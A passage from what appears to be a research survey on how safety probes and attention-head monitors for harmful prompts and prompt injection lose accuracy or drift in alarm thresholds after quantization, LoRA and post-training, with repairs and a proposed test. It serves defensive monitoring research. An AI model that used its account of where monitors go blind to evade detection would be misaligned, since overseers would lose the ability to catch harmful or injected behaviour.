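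Five of the updates were forms of quantization. The other seven used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, to add to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, the setting Duan used, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W holds. The developer can keep BA separate or merge it into W. QLoRA trains the same kind of add-on for a model whose weights are already rounded to 4 bits.

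Duan counted a fall of 0.05 or more in AUC (the same measure as AUROC) as a big drop, and a final AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, five formats | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

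Merging the add-on into the model made almost no difference, so the damage came from the change in the weights, not from how the software applied it. Rounding the weights to 4 bits did little harm on its own, which suggests that QLoRA's larger losses came from training on top of the rounded weights.

The task mattered as much as the update. In the next table, recall is the share of positive cases that a probe detects at a given false-alarm rate.

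| Task | Median AUC before | Big drops | Median recall lost at 1% false alarms | Median recall lost at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 6.7 points | 13.8 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 10.0 points | 8.7 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | 11.7 points | 6.9 points |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | 7.9% | 3.3 points | 1.7 points |

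These rates combine quantized and fine-tuned models, which hides how badly fine-tuning affected the privacy probes. Those probes had big drops in 360 of 630 cells. Quantization caused only 16 big drops across all four tasks, so at least 344 of the 420 fine-tuned privacy cells (82%) had one.

A small fall in AUC can matter because AUC averages over every threshold, whereas a deployed monitor uses one strict threshold. The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUC but nearly 12 points of recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. However, Duan's test sets had at most 300 prompts, about half of them negative, so the 1% rate depends on one or two prompts. The recall losses at a 5% rate are more reliable.

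Training a model on a behaviour did not always break the probe that monitors it. Fine-tuning on safety data left the refusal-compliance probes fairly stable, whereas fine-tuning on privacy data degraded the privacy probes most. Duan suggests that privacy probes rely on fine details of the text, and that training may displace these details more easily than a broad concept such as harm.

Duan also tried to predict the losses from information available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the task, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. For a type of update left out of the predictor's training data, predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table. For a left-out model, the gain was small (0.67 against 0.64), as expected with data from only two models. Such predictions could help a developer decide which monitors to test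 first, but not which to skip.

### Realigning the activations

New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC across 42 cells. The activations still contained the information, but in a form that the old probes did not decode correctly. A repair that takes fewer resources is to keep the old probe and translate the new activations back into the old coordinates.

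To keep using a frozen probe after an update, the developer runs the same prompts through both versions of the model and fits a matrix A that maps each new activation x′ as closely as possible onto the old one. The probe then scores Ax′. Suppose the old model represents a harmful prompt as (2, 0) and a harmless one as (−2, 0), and the probe reads the first coordinate. If an update rotates the activations by 90°, the two prompts move to (0, 2) and (0, −2), and both score zero. A matrix that reverses the rotation restores the original scores. The fit needs no labels because it only pairs activations from the same prompt, but the developer must keep the old model or its activations.

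Duan tried realignment in 216 cells. The probe needed repair in 111 of them, and realignment repaired it every time. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. This criterion is lenient, but most results well exceeded it. The privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment returned them to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Matrices fitted on mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on the true correspondence between the two models.

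Realignment may be less dependable under heavier training. According to Shire and Kim, *Fighting the Drift*, an anonymous conference submission from October 2026, tracked frozen probes through the post-training of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Realignment closed much of the gap to a newly trained probe, but in some cases it fell short or made the probe worse. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Undoing a rotation of the activation space corrected only about half of the drift, and full recovery also required stretching or skewing the space in roughly 16 to 64 directions.

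### From a base model to its successors

Tsatsos applied probes from four base models to their instruction-tuned and distilled successors and reached a more optimistic conclusion than Duan. The AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, which was not in the probes' training data.

The measured rotation did not predict these changes well. Rotation alone would have left the probes with 82 to 86% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts in the distilled models, but they kept 88 to 98%. This suggests that part of the movement was in directions the probes do not measure. Directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts. A large angle between the old and new safety directions is therefore weak evidence that a monitor has failed.

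A frozen probe can keep its old accuracy and still do worse than a probe trained on the new model. On the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, the old probe had an AUC of 0.897, while one that Tsatsos trained on the distilled model reached 0.930. In all eight comparisons, the new probes also did better than the original probes had done on the base model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar gain for probes that detect true statements in OLMo-3, regardless of the number of training labels.

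In studies of models with public checkpoints, most of the change occurs during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first step of post-training. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the probe directions for OLMo's SFT version and the two later versions were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. The base model's direction had a similarity of only 0.72 with theirs at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), probe accuracy on OLMo-2-7B rose from 0.79 to 0.95 with SFT and then levelled off. *Fighting the Drift* also found most of the loss after SFT, according to Shire and Kim. Reinforcement learning may change activations very little. Tsatsos excluded reinforcement-learning checkpoints because their activations for each prompt had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base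 model's, which was too little change to test a probe.

All of this fits Duan's view that the information usually survives. The studies differ on how much accuracy a frozen probe loses, and two choices of method may partly explain why.

One difference between the studies is the choice of layer. Duan pooled results from six fixed layers, whereas Tsatsos used the layers where a simple classifier had worked best on the base model. Shire and Kim also chose the best layer beforehand, and at that layer no AUROC in their main comparisons changed by more than 0.006. At other layers, AUROC fell by as much as 0.106.

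The studies also differ in which tokens they read. Duan read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of plain text, and Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt or the whole user message. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss when they read the text itself, but only partly when they read the position where the answer forms. In four of six model families, even new probes did worse at that position after post-training than before, on at least one set of texts. Attention Tracker reads attention from the last token of the prompt, so the same kind of change may affect it.

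### Alarm thresholds

A monitor can keep ranking prompts correctly while its alarm threshold becomes useless. In the most detailed study of this, published in November 2026, Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe or threshold. They made 18 comparisons across 16 public updates. False alarms at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one.

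The table shows seven of the comparisons. The ratio is an average over repeated splits of the data.

| Update | False alarms, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base → instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base → instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base → instruct | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
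| OLMo-2-7B, base → SFT | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SFT → preference-tuned | 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The last row is the most worrying for safety because the probe detected only half as many harmful prompts as before, even though its AUROC barely changed. None of the 18 probes met Duan's criteria for a stale monitor.

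Updates that started from a base model moved the threshold most often, but the difference could come from the input format. Shire and Kim gave plain text to both models in nine comparisons, all starting from a base model, while most of the other nine started from instruct models and used chat templates. *The Base Case*, another anonymous submission from October 2026, offers some independent support for the idea that the starting model matters. According to Shire and Kim, it tested OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B with thresholds set for 5% false alarms and found that rankings held while thresholds drifted, with less drift when the starting model had already been through post-training.

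The mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores explain most of the drift. If those scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the false-alarm rate at threshold T is

rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 2.33, the rate is 1%. Raising the mean to 0.5 brings it to 3.4%, and widening the standard deviation to 1.2 as well brings it to 6.4%. Sparse autoencoders offer a possible reason for such shifts. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, in *Feature Drift* (2026), propose that the base model's features stay relevant after fine-tuning but that their distribution changes.

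With this formula, the developer can check an updated model without new labels. The developer scores a stored set of harmless prompts, estimates the new rate and raises a flag if it has doubled or halved. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, the check flagged 92% of the real changes of that size and correctly raised no flag in 90% of the remaining cases. A rule based on Duan's AUC criteria flagged only 2% of the real changes. Counting alarms on the stored prompts worked about as well as the formula.

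To repair the threshold, the developer moves it to about the tenth highest of the new scores for 1,000 harmless prompts. Shire and Kim tested this in nine comparisons, and the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Detection did not always recover. On one dataset, the updated Mistral-7B probe flagged 63% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, compared with 71% before the update.

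The harmless prompts used to set the threshold also have to resemble real traffic. After Phi-3-mini was updated to Phi-3.5-mini, false alarms rose by only 17% on prompts like those used to set the threshold, but more than doubled on XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words. Tsatsos found that even before the model changed, a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts.

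Realignment did not solve the threshold problem. Shire and Kim fitted the matrix both as a rotation and as an unrestricted linear map. The false-alarm rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases they tried with the linear map, and in 13 of the 27 with the rotation. A developer who uses Duan's repair therefore still needs to measure the false-alarm rate afterwards.

Very little training can make a fixed threshold miss its target false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. At matched amounts of training, the safety data moved the false-alarm rate 5.5 to 5.8 times as far from its target as Alpaca did, measured on a logarithmic scale and averaged over layers. With both datasets, the shift was largest after 25 training steps, the smallest amount they tried. They ran each fine-tune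 only once, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

### Portable probes

Realignment needs a new matrix for every update. Bakker and Louizos avoid this by giving the probe only each prompt's angles to their fixed reference examples, called anchors:

R(x) = [∠(g(x), g(a₁)), …, ∠(g(x), g(a_k))]

Here g(x) joins the residual-stream vectors from all layers into one long vector, and a₁ to a_k are the anchors. With 300 anchors, the probe receives 300 angles, regardless of the model's width or depth. To use the probe on a new model, the developer runs the anchors through that model once and needs no labels.

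Rotating the whole space does not change the angles between vectors, so a pure rotation does not affect this method. Stretching the space or adding the same vector to every activation can still affect it, so alarm thresholds could drift. Bakker and Louizos do not report what happens to a frozen threshold.

The portable probes worked well between some unrelated models. For detecting unsafe completions, probes that Bakker and Louizos trained and tested on the same model had an average AUROC of 0.95 on one dataset and 0.88 on another. Probes carried over from a different model scored 0.86 and 0.84. Ordinary probes did no better than chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though the two models have the same width and depth.

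Transfer also clearly failed in some cases. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred safety probes scored 0.58 and 0.67, although the first figure is very uncertain because so few completions were unsafe. A transferred probe that predicts whether a maths solution will be correct scored 0.52 on the same model, while one trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored about 0.79. The model therefore encoded the information, but in a form the transferred probe could not use. An absence of alarms does not show whether a probe still works, so a developer needs some labelled cases from the new model to check.

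Bakker and Louizos also repeated part of Duan's test on two Qwen2.5 models, and their portable probes degraded less than ordinary ones after LoRA and QLoRA training. Shire and Kim report that the ordinary probes lost 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUROC under LoRA, averaged over layers. Those probes used XSTest, the dataset on which Duan's probes had been steadiest, and one of the models was a size that Duan also tested. A monitor that still works after one fine-tune may therefore fail after another that uses different training data.

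### Why heads may behave differently

Duan's figure of 43% is not an estimate of how often a head-based monitor would fail after LoRA training. The residual stream is the sum of what every head and MLP block writes, so a probe on it can still work when one head takes over part of another's contribution. Suppose head A adds 2 along the direction that the probe reads, and after an update it adds 0.5 while head B adds the other 1.5. The probe's score is unchanged, but a monitor that reads only head A has lost three-quarters of its signal.

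The opposite can also happen. A head's attention weights depend on its queries and keys, not on the coordinates of the residual stream. If an update rotates the stream by a matrix R and also changes the head's query matrix from W_Q to W_Q Rᵀ, the query stays the same:

(W_Q Rᵀ)(R x) = W_Q x

If the keys adjust in the same way, the head attends exactly as before, but a frozen probe on the residual stream could fail completely. Real training will not compensate this precisely, but the example shows that a probe can fail without the head failing.

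Probes and heads can also respond to different things in an unchanged model. Gupta and Tembey compared Attention Tracker with PIShield, a linear probe on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, PIShield had an AUROC of 0.898 for failed injections but only 0.637 for successful ones. Attention Tracker, as described earlier, did much better on successful ones. The same pattern held on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, though PIShield did better there overall. An update that makes a model resist more attacks could therefore improve PIShield's performance and worsen Attention Tracker's.

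Threshold drift is the finding most likely to apply to attention heads, because it can affect any detector that compares a number with a fixed threshold.

### Testing a frozen list of heads

None of the main studies of injection-tracking heads chose heads on one version of a model and then ran the detector on the next version with the same heads and threshold. *LongGuard* comes closest because it compares heads before and after fine-tuning, but those heads find unsafe passages in long texts and do not track injections.

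The missing experiment would not be difficult:

1. Take a chat model and several successors that keep its head numbering. These could include 8-bit and 4-bit versions, LoRA fine-tunes on general, safety and tool-use data, and a later release built on the same weights.
2. On the original model, select heads twice with separate calibration prompts, to measure how much the list varies when nothing has changed.
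3. Set the threshold for 1% false alarms on several thousand harmless prompts that contain emails, documents and tool results.
4. On each successor, compare four detectors on the same inputs: the old heads with the old threshold, the old heads with a new threshold, new heads with a new threshold, and random heads from the same layers with a new threshold.
5. Report false alarms and detection rates, with successful and failed injections counted separately.

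The comparisons would help tell the possible causes apart. Suppose the old heads catch 40% of successful injections with the old threshold and 80% with a new one, while newly selected heads catch 83%. Then most of the loss came from the threshold, and the old heads are still nearly as good as the new ones. If random heads also caught 80%, the signal would be spread so widely that the choice of heads hardly mattered. If the new threshold instead raised the old heads' catch rate only to 45%, they would have lost much of their role, or other heads would have become more informative.

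The number of harmless prompts matters because the target rate is low. With 1,000 prompts, a true rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, and with 5,000 the standard error is 0.14 points. The experiment should also include a frozen probe on the residual stream, to show whether heads are more stable than probes under the same updates. For safety heads, researchers could replace the injections with harmful requests and ablate the old and new heads in both versions.

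### Failure modes and checks

A head-based monitor can go wrong after an update in at least four ways, and they call for different checks.

| What happened to the heads | What the operator may notice | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A head lost its role | Attacked and clean inputs are harder to tell apart | Rerun the selection, and compare the change in the list with the variation between searches of one model |
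| The heads kept their roles at a different scale | Far more alarms, or almost none | Reset the threshold on harmless inputs |
| New heads joined them | Nothing, until some attacks succeed unnoticed | Rerun the selection, and test attacks that succeed against the new version |
| The heads no longer exist | An error, or plausible numbers from unrelated heads | Select heads from scratch |

When a detector averages several heads, one head losing its role can look like all of them changing scale. Suppose a detector averages the share of attention that three heads put on the user's instruction, and sounds an alarm when the average falls below 0.45. Each head puts 0.60 on the instruction for clean inputs and 0.20 for attacked ones. After an update, one head puts 0.10 on the instruction whatever the input. The average is now 0.43 for clean inputs and 0.17 for attacked ones, so every clean input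 sets off the alarm. The operator would see nearly the same averages if all three heads had instead weakened to 0.43 for clean inputs and 0.14 for attacked ones.

A lower threshold would stop the false alarms in both cases, but in the first case the detector would then depend on two heads instead of three, and another update could leave it with one. Logging each head separately distinguishes the two cases, and the developer should rerun the head selection before moving the threshold. A longer list also gives some protection. With twenty heads, the loss of one would lower the clean average only from 0.60 to 0.575, and the old threshold would still work.

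A change in the list of heads could be noise, so it doesn't by itself show that a role has moved. Searching each version twice and comparing the two results, as described earlier, shows how much of the change noise could explain.

New heads are harder to notice because the old ones may keep working as before. Even a new search can miss them, for example if they act at the end of a chain of thought or attend more to the instruction during an attack. Testing the whole detector on successful attacks is therefore a better safeguard than inspecting the list of heads.

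An operator who does not know whether the new model comes from a separate training run can check quickly by running long stored prompts through both versions and comparing the attention patterns of each listed head. A lightly fine-tuned successor should match closely on most heads, while a retrained model usually will not. If the match is poor, the operator should start again from the full set of heads. The model may have stopped using a head's output even if the head's attention patterns still match.

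Selecting heads again takes the least work in maintaining a monitor. Attention Tracker's calibration set is so small that reusing an old list of heads would save little computation. Gathering thousands of harmless prompts and a collection of successful attacks takes more work. The developer can reuse the harmless prompts for as long as they resemble real traffic, but has to run the attacks again on every version, because an injection that worked on the old model may fail on the new one. Gupta and Tembey had an AI judge examine each response twice and sent disagreements and unclear cases for further review. They counted an attack as successful only if the response visibly carried out the injected instruction. A monitoring team would need similar labels after each update.
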